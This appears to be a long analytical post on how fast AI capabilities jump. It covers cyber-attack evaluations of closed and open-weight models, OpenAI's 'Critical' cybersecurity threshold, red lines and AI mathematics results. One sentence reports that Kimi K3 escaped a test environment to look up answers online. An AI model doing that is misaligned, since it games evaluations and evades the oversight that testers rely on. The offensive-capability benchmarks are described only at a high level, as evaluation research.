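AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All the closed models in its comparison came out before April. A lag of 4 to 7 months stays constant only if the followers improve as fast as the leaders did, and the leaders had just gained about seven months on the old trend. Followers who kept to the old pace would need that much longer:

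- If open-weight models make the jump too: 4 to 7 months after April, or August to November 2026.
- If they stay on the old trend: 11 to 14 months after April, or March to June 2027.

The two ranges are four months apart, so the open-weight models released in the autumn could show which was closer to the truth.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July. The table compares CAISI's figures with the earlier ones for the 32-step attack and ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws.

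| Model | Weights | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished runs, out of 10 | Full exploits, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Closed | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | Closed | 22 | 3 | – |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | – | 6 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2, June | Open | 11 | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3, July | Open | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading US models, July | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | 20 |

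Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. It finished the attack once, a little over three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Its average of 17 steps was about level with Opus 4.6, which was just over five months old. It had not begun to catch up in writing full exploits, though it got further than GLM-5.2 on the earlier stages.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps on 23 October. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November and described the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training on text.

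On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Martin (2026) gives the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the easiest network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither could complete the attack on the hardest network.

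With so few attempts, the scores can't show which model is better. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. But Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks, so a model roughly level with Mythos 5 has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview at attacking undefended simulated networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about seven months after the April announcement and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

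This is in the last month of the range that assumed open-weight models would make the jump too, and at least four months before the range that assumed they would not. It is also two months before Sherman's range begins. Sherman's estimate could still be right for widespread use, because few people own a computer that can run this model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. People can rent such machines, though, and Martin reports that each successful attack cost AISI about $42.

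It is less clear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7%. We can't compare these figures with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 on ExploitBench. Moonshot's test allows three attempts and is probably much easier, since Kimi K3 solved a third of its tasks but wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

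### Signs of a common cause

GPT-5.5 is not evidence of a cascade, because OpenAI must have been working on it before April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that before the release the company ran its full set of safety tests and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It could hardly have trained the model and done all that in the 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. Even Landy's sub-four-minute mile came 46 days after Bannister's. OpenAI may have heard rumours about its rival's model, or hurried the release, but that could have changed the date by only a few weeks.

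The Decoder reports that AISI saw the attacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. GPT-5.5 therefore serves as a rough comparison. It was two to three months ahead of the old trend with little or no help from Mythos Preview, so some common cause was already speeding up the field.

Moonshot had much more time to react. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived four to seven months earlier than expected from the old trend and the old lag combined. GPT-5.5 was two to three months early, and subtracting that leaves one to five months to explain. This estimate is crude because it combines results from different tests and assumes that the common cause had not grown stronger by the autumn.

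An experiment by Moonshot suggests that it had. According to Maier, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as post-training continued. It traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that is only partly true, because the reinforcement learning included security tasks.

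Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. A version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks, compared with 81% for the released model:

- Rise from Kimi K3 with the security data: 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points.
- Rise without it: 81.0 − 33.3 = 47.7 points.
- Share of the rise that remained: 47.7 ÷ 57.2 = 83%.

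Percentages bunch together near 100%, so this overstates the share a little. On the S-shaped scale that capability indexes use, the share is about 73%. On either measure, most of the improvement came without the security data that Moonshot removed, as we would expect if better coding skills produced the improvement. Some security material may have slipped through the filter, and nobody outside the company has repeated the experiment. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that a rival could reach this level without setting out to copy Anthropic's model.

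### What Mythos Preview did change

The announcement had a lot of influence, mostly on defenders, testers and governments. The money Anthropic and OpenAI committed went into searching software for flaws, though investors may also have taken it as a sign that companies would pay for the ability to find them.

Mythos Preview may also have helped rivals catch up by prompting new tests. AISI said in May that it was building harder networks because the latest models had reached the limits of its existing ones, and the new networks made December's comparison possible. Rivals can train on public tests of this kind or use them to find their models' weaknesses. But ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out within weeks of the announcement, so their developers had probably started work on them before it.

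Rivals could copy few of Anthropic's methods, because the company kept its training advances secret. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, was also difficult because hardly anyone had access to Mythos Preview's answers. In July The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at writing exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on answers from commercially available models, which were much weaker at writing exploits or refused to help.

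US government restrictions slowed the spread. Martin reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, then two weeks later let it offer the model to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 approved organisations. GPT-5.5 had gone on general sale two months earlier without such a limit.

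Moonshot removed security data, which made its model about ten points worse at writing exploits. The company said it did not want open weights to extend the limits of AI hacking. Alarm over Mythos Preview may have contributed to that caution, but Constantin notes that Kimi K3 had also caused alarm in August by escaping from a test environment to look up the answers online.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

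Reasoning models are an earlier case in which the first success probably did help a follower. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after o1's preview, and published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. That was a little over four months after o1's preview and just over six weeks after the full version. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the full o1.

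Besides demonstrating that it could be done, OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through problems at length, and published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but hid the full reasoning from customers and left out the details of the training. DeepSeek therefore knew which direction to take and roughly how much accuracy it could gain from more computing, but had to work out the method itself.

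DeepSeek was well placed to catch up with o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, it had published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1, and had tried it on school mathematics. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model anyway, but in its report on R1 it credited OpenAI as the first to improve results by making a model reason for longer. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but accepted that the web pages it used may have included some of those answers.

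DeepSeek then published much more than OpenAI had. It explained how to reward a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and it let anyone download the trained model. Moonshot used the same broad technique on a far larger scale for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model may therefore have depended more on what OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed in 2024 and 2025 than on Anthropic's announcement in April 2026.

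## Thresholds, company goals and forecasting questions set in advance

It is easier to tell whether an ability has arrived if someone has written down beforehand what would count, because otherwise people can choose the standard after seeing the result. A company that wants its safety rules to bind it also has reason to write them early, because the pressure to relax them will be greatest when a valuable model is almost ready to sell.

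OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous abilities, in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were then well short of those abilities, and the company wanted a plan for when they got closer. The framework's highest level for cybersecurity came into use in the summer of 2026.

### The Critical level

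OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity ability in February 2026. The next level up is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity, and write working exploits for them, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

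A hardened system is one whose owners have added defences and closed the easy ways in.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model had reached it. Two days later the company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

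The threshold affected OpenAI's work before the company decided that Astra had crossed it. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). But researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

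OpenAI's September announcement was worded more loosely than its framework. The framework requires a model to work "without human intervention", whereas the announcement describes a model that can work without a person "guiding each step", provided it has the right tools and access. The framework also requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples, though serious, covered only two, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

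### Easy, medium, hard and elite

The security company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes 226 challenges that use current, real software and devices with no planted flaws. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
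| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 | 15% | 38% |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but its labels were evidently an unreliable guide to what was difficult for the models. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. If OpenAI had set its threshold at half of the easy challenges, Astra would have passed it comfortably, but it would have fallen well short of a threshold of half the medium ones.

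Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which counts against a rating that depends on hardened targets. In the test where Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed another flaw to escape it. OpenAI's experts reported a sandbox escape of this kind. They may have given the model more time or better tools, or Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened". Whatever the reason, two competent teams tested the same model and reached conclusions that would put it on different sides of the threshold.

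OpenAI also ran Astra on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws on which Mythos Preview had written 21 full exploits. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have read about these flaws during training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. OpenAI says that Astra did much better than Sol on the new version too, so the improvement was real. During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have remembered from its training. But if the threshold had been set at 90% on ExploitBench, Astra would have clearly passed on the old version and clearly failed on the new one.

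### Zero Energy

The best evidence for the second condition came three months later. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks and, unlike them, has no route planted for an attacker to find. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find a way through on their own.

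AISI spent five months on the network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. The table gives the results reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
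| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure prevented GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even that is far higher than Mythos Preview's three in ten on a much easier network. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its networks before.

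The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, which matters because the test was supposed to show whether a model could find its own way through. The lack of defenders matters too, because Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests (52% against 51%), and at Zero Energy nobody was trying to detect it for 42 hours. AISI nonetheless said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating.

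Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Models saturated the test the first time AISI used it. Successful runs went from none to all between one OpenAI model and the next, so the results don't show how close Sol came to succeeding or how much harder a network the Astra models could have handled. The two Astra models' results differ only in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed over 60% less of each.

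### One crossing or several

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical | The start of precautions |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra is Critical | The official crossing |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | First use by customers, with safeguards on |
| 10–13 November | AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | First outside test of whole attacks on a hardened network |
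| 1 December | AISI publishes its results | When the public could see that evidence |

The ability behind the rating probably arrived in stages, even though the rating has one official date. Astra improved during training, and OpenAI could learn how good it was only by stopping to test it. The two conditions could also be met at different times. OpenAI's September evidence was mainly about finding and exploiting flaws, while AISI's was about carrying out a whole attack.

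The date is even less clear when other companies' models are included. In April, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that escaped the sandboxes of both a browser and an operating system, much like OpenAI's example in September. OpenAI's framework covers only its own models, so nobody had to decide whether the April exploit was Critical. 1 September is the right date for OpenAI, but the evidence for AI in general only narrows the date to some time between April and September.

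The step from Sol to Astra was still large. The average success rate on Irregular's multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%, so the improvement would have been obvious even without a threshold.

### An automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. OpenAI used "intern" to mean a system that can do clearly specified research under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

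Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. Some people at OpenAI would have chosen an earlier date. The Information reported in July that Noam Brown, a senior researcher, would already choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

Much of the evidence OpenAI gave in September measured how much AI was used. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of AI agents for every working day of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures show that researchers found the agents worth running, but not how often the agents finished a job. OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether tasks had succeeded, excluding those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the tasks judged successful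 in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

That is compatible with the definition, which allows for human direction. Someone who takes "intern" to mean a worker who can be left alone for a few days would say OpenAI had not yet met its goal.

The company gave figures for unaided work on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. OpenAI had never published a pass mark, and the choice of one would have moved the date by more than a year. Assume that the rate rose in a straight line and keeps doing so:

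- Rate of improvement: 23 points in 7 months, or about 3.3 points a month.
- One task in three: reached in June 2026.
- One task in two: due in November 2026.
- Four tasks in five: due in August 2027.

A forecast from two data points is unreliable, and tasks of a few days would presumably take longer to reach each mark. But the example shows that September 2026, the date OpenAI had promised, was one of several reasonable dates.

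The average also hides a large difference between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 40% to 60% of the total, the average success rate would rise from 47% to 57% even if the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI's data show that researchers used agents for monitoring much more in September than in January, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from a change in the work.

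OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. It will be even harder to check whether a system can do this than whether an intern has finished an assignment.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, players explore small game-like environments without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

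The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores below in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The September score comes from OpenAI.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | – | Under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | – | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
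| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The setup is the software that shows a model the game, records what has happened and passes on the model's moves. Changing it raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 points. September's score of 99.9% probably didn't come from the standard setup either, since OpenAI's newer model scored much lower with that setup two months later.

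The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, and Anthropic's model was ahead there. For dating the ability, the adapted setup seems reasonable as long as it contains no hints about the games, because people may also take notes in whatever way suits them. By that standard, AI systems could do this by September, when Astra also needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels. Requiring a perfect score would move the date to November, but neither November result was a perfect score in the standard setup.

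Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in six months. This shows that models became much better at this kind of game, but not whether they did so in one step or several. People who design such tests look for tasks that current models fail, so the first scores are bound to be near zero and are little evidence of how close the models are to succeeding. ARC-AGI-3 also had no earlier trend from which to measure a jump.

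### Four conditions on Metaculus

A company can stretch its own definition, so forecasting websites try to write rules that strangers can apply. Since 2020 Metaculus, one of the best-known, has asked when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. A single system has to do all of the following:

- Pass a typed conversation test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the standard needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
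- Score at least 90% on Winograd puzzles, which test whether a reader can tell what a word such as "it" refers to.
- Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

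A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a credible statement from the developer.

Without the clause about ten SAT papers, AI would have reached the required mark by March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800. The question gives 600 as an example of the required mark. But a model trained on much of the web probably fails the clause, however good it is at mathematics, because old SAT papers are easy to find online. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, and on a strict reading it might still not qualify. To satisfy the clause, a company would have to filter SAT papers out of its training data, which it has little commercial reason to do.

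GPT-4 also came close to meeting the Winograd condition in 2023. It scored 87.5% on a standard set of these puzzles, so it would have passed if the pass mark had been 85%. The Atari condition could keep the question open simply because nobody runs the test, since a company earns nothing by having its best model play a game from 1984.

Requiring all four also delays the date, much as requiring all 32 steps does in the network attack. If the four conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met by a certain year, the chance of meeting all four by then would be only 41%. The real figure would be higher, because a better general model helps with all four.

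Forecasters were still predicting dates for the question in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues reported that estimates for it and for a stricter version that includes robotics had moved from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025. The rules are clear enough that two people would usually agree on whether a system had met them. They capture what people mean by general AI less well, since a plainly general system could fail because of what was in its training data.

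### What AI researchers would look for

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*) asked 25 researchers which milestones would show that AI was starting to speed up its own development. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, and a professor gave the example of a model that writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. Five researchers mentioned existence proofs, such as an AI system training a model with 7 billion parameters almost entirely by itself, even if it could not do so reliably.

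Other proposals concerned judgement. A doctoral student would be impressed by an AI system that devised a new training method and showed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at telling good research ideas from bad ones in fields they had not been trained on. Another interviewee suggested watching for models to become less "spiky", or more evenly good at different things. OpenAI's agents were still spiky in October, with 79% on one kind of work and 25% on another.

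One researcher at a leading AI company proposed a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, as a milestone. He thought horizons were doubling about every four months and that it would take perhaps five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would put the milestone in the spring of 2027. Progress then went faster than he had assumed. In March 2026, METR's central estimate for Mythos Preview was already 16 hours, and 40 hours was within the margin of error. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, the leading models would have reached 40 hours in about September, but nobody can confirm that they did because METR can't reliably measure horizons that long.

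### Whether to draw the line at all

The interviewers also asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Opinion was divided. A former researcher at a leading company summed up the case in favour by calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule doesn't need anyone to have good judgement at the time, and outsiders can see when a company breaks it.

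Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose concrete triggers for revising their plans, such as AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46% is not comparable with the second trigger, because it measures success on tasks that take two to four hours rather than the share of all research that AI has taken over. AI could complete every task of that length while people still did most of the work that mattered. A government that adopted this trigger would have to say in advance how to measure that share.

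As a forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues, the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The SAT clause and the two versions of ExploitBench are examples of this. A vaguer line, such as OpenAI's "many hardened" systems, stays closer to the risk but leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

The researchers also worried about timing. One pointed out that a threshold set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would not help when people needed it. Another thought that AI might reach a chosen threshold and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Detection also comes late, because developers learn what a model can do by testing it after much of the training, and outsiders often test it later still. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI dealt with this by acting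 once it could no longer rule out the danger, about four weeks before it was sure. This seems to be the best part of how it handled the rating, and other developers could do the same without agreeing on what Critical means.

Some of the sceptics preferred compulsory reporting to red lines. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track how far AI has automated their research. If companies regularly published figures such as 23% and 46%, readers could apply their own thresholds, though someone outside the company would need to check the figures.

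A developer that judges its own progress may be tempted to overstate or understate it. OpenAI's declaration that it met the intern goal on schedule deserves more suspicion than its Critical rating, because the declaration made the company look reliable and had no downside for it. The rating made the model look powerful, but it also delayed the release and restricted what customers could do with the model, and AISI's tests later supported the rating. At the same time, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were strong enough to release a Critical model. Zero Energy provides no evidence about the safeguards, because AISI ran that test with them switched off.

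## Mathematics, from prime gaps in 2013 to AI proofs in 2026

In May 2013 news spread that Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many differ by only 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody had proved any finite limit before, so there was no earlier trend to measure a jump against. Within a year other mathematicians had lowered the limit to 246, where it stayed.

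### Prime gaps

All the proofs follow the same plan. Choose k offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, and look at the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6. (The offsets 0, 2 and 4 would be no use, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3.) If at least two of the k numbers are prime for infinitely many values of n, then infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than the distance from the smallest offset to the largest. To prove that, give each n a weight w(n) of zero or more, let P(n) count the primes among the k numbers, and show that, for every large N,

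Σ w(n) × (P(n) − 1) > 0, with n running from N to 2N

If the sum is positive, P(n) is at least 2 for some n in the range. More offsets make it easier to prove that the sum is positive, but they also spread further apart, so the aim is to use as few as possible.

| Date | Who | Offsets needed | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath8a | 632 | 4,680 |
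| November 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath8b | 50 | 246 |

In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had found weights that fell just short. Their argument depended on how evenly primes spread among the remainders when you divide them by a number d. A theorem from 1965 guarantees an even spread, on average, for d up to about the square root of the primes, but they needed slightly larger values of d. Zhang extended the range for values of d that have only small prime factors.

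In June 2013 the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao and others started an open online collaboration called Polymath8. They improved Zhang's estimate, the weights and the choice of offsets, and by the end of July they had cut the limit about 15,000-fold. This was a cascade in the strict sense, because they were refining a proof that nobody had seen before May.

Maynard's result is harder to classify, because his limit of 600 doesn't use Zhang's proof. He let the weights depend on the divisors of each of the k numbers separately, instead of on the divisors of their product, and with these weights the 1965 theorem was enough. Tao independently found much the same idea at about the same time. Someone could have found it at any time after 2005, but Zhang's proof seems to have given Maynard and Tao a reason to look. Tao, at least, was working on the problem because of Zhang.

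Polymath8b then used computers to tune Maynard's weights. By 2014 the participants had lowered the limit nearly as far as they could with what mathematicians knew about how primes spread among remainders. The limit falls to 12 if a well-known conjecture about how evenly primes spread is true, and to 6 if a stronger one is. Methods of this kind face a separate obstacle below 6, because they can't distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. In 2023 Julia Stadlmann improved the collaboration's estimate of how primes spread, which tightened the limits for larger clusters of primes but not for pairs. The record for pairs was still 246 in 2025.

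Progress on superconductors followed a similar course after 1986, with rapid gains from variations on a new idea and then a long wait.

### The olympiad bet

The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022 Christiano recorded how likely each of them thought it was that an AI system built before one of the contests up to 2025 would be able to win gold. He put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

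In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems within the contest's time limits and failed to solve the sixth.

Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards have favoured Yudkowsky's view by two to one. That is a modest shift. If the event had not happened, the odds would have moved even less, to 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour (92 ÷ 84).

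It is even weaker evidence about sudden progress. AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, but fast improvement can still be gradual. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems and needed people to translate the questions. So a slightly worse version came first, as expected from Christiano's general argument. But when the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to publicly available models, the best scored only 13 points, so someone with access only to those models would have seen a much bigger jump.

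Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which both models missed. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants managed, but the hardest problem under the rule that year was the third.

### The first open problems

Open problems, unlike olympiad problems, have no known answer. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, used 49. AlphaEvolve writes many variations of a program and keeps those that score best, so it suits problems where a computer can score the answer.

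That October some OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that were already published. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash to the announcement. By January 2026 AI systems were solving some Erdős problems themselves, mostly ones that few people had tried.

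In February OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions. A much more famous problem followed in May. Erdős had asked 80 years earlier how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek reports that OpenAI resolved the problem with a general-purpose model during a trial on a collection of Erdős problems.

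Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that results like this one "function as an existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) say that two events of the summer, one of them a result in mathematics, led them to set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation and physical science. Some of their results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months. They write that models could do this work "before we noticed".

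On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which puts the cost of finding all the solutions at about $2,000. How impressive the results are depends on how many other problems the model tried, since solving ten out of ten would be far more impressive than solving ten out of a thousand.

### A century ahead of trend

The result that helped inspire Gusev and Bernal Neira concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. Their positions determine how irregularly the primes are spread. In August Anthropic described an attempt on the hypothesis by an unreleased Claude model. An employee who was not a mathematician had told the model to "take a real stab" at the problem and let it choose its methods. According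 to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty helper agents. It proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, which falls short of the full hypothesis but improves on the previous best of about 42%, from 2020.

For this record we can calculate a jump, because mathematicians had been raising it for decades. In 1974 Norman Levinson reached about 34%.

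- Past rate: 42 − 34 = 8 points in 46 years, or about 0.17 points a year.
- New progress: 66 − 42 = 24 points, which is about 138 years' worth at that rate.
- Time elapsed since the last record: 6 years.
- Size of the jump: about 132 years ahead of trend.

That is a large jump even by the standard AI Impacts used for ships and bridges. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead was tiny by comparison, but AI Impacts' method would compare that lead with the rapid progress of other AI systems, and Claude's result here with the progress of people, who had been gaining a sixth of a point a year. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, but none of that progress appeared in this record until a model was good enough to contribute. Aeroplanes entered the Atlantic speed record in much the same way.

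How far a result is ahead of trend can depend heavily on where the trend starts. Another old question is how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Mathematicians express the answer as an exponent, ω, and a lower ω means less work. The best known bound fell from 2.807 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, then only to 2.3713 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that lowered it to 2.25, which was about 13 years ahead of the trend measured from 1969 but nearly a thousand years ahead of the trend measured from 1990.

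### 372 results on one day

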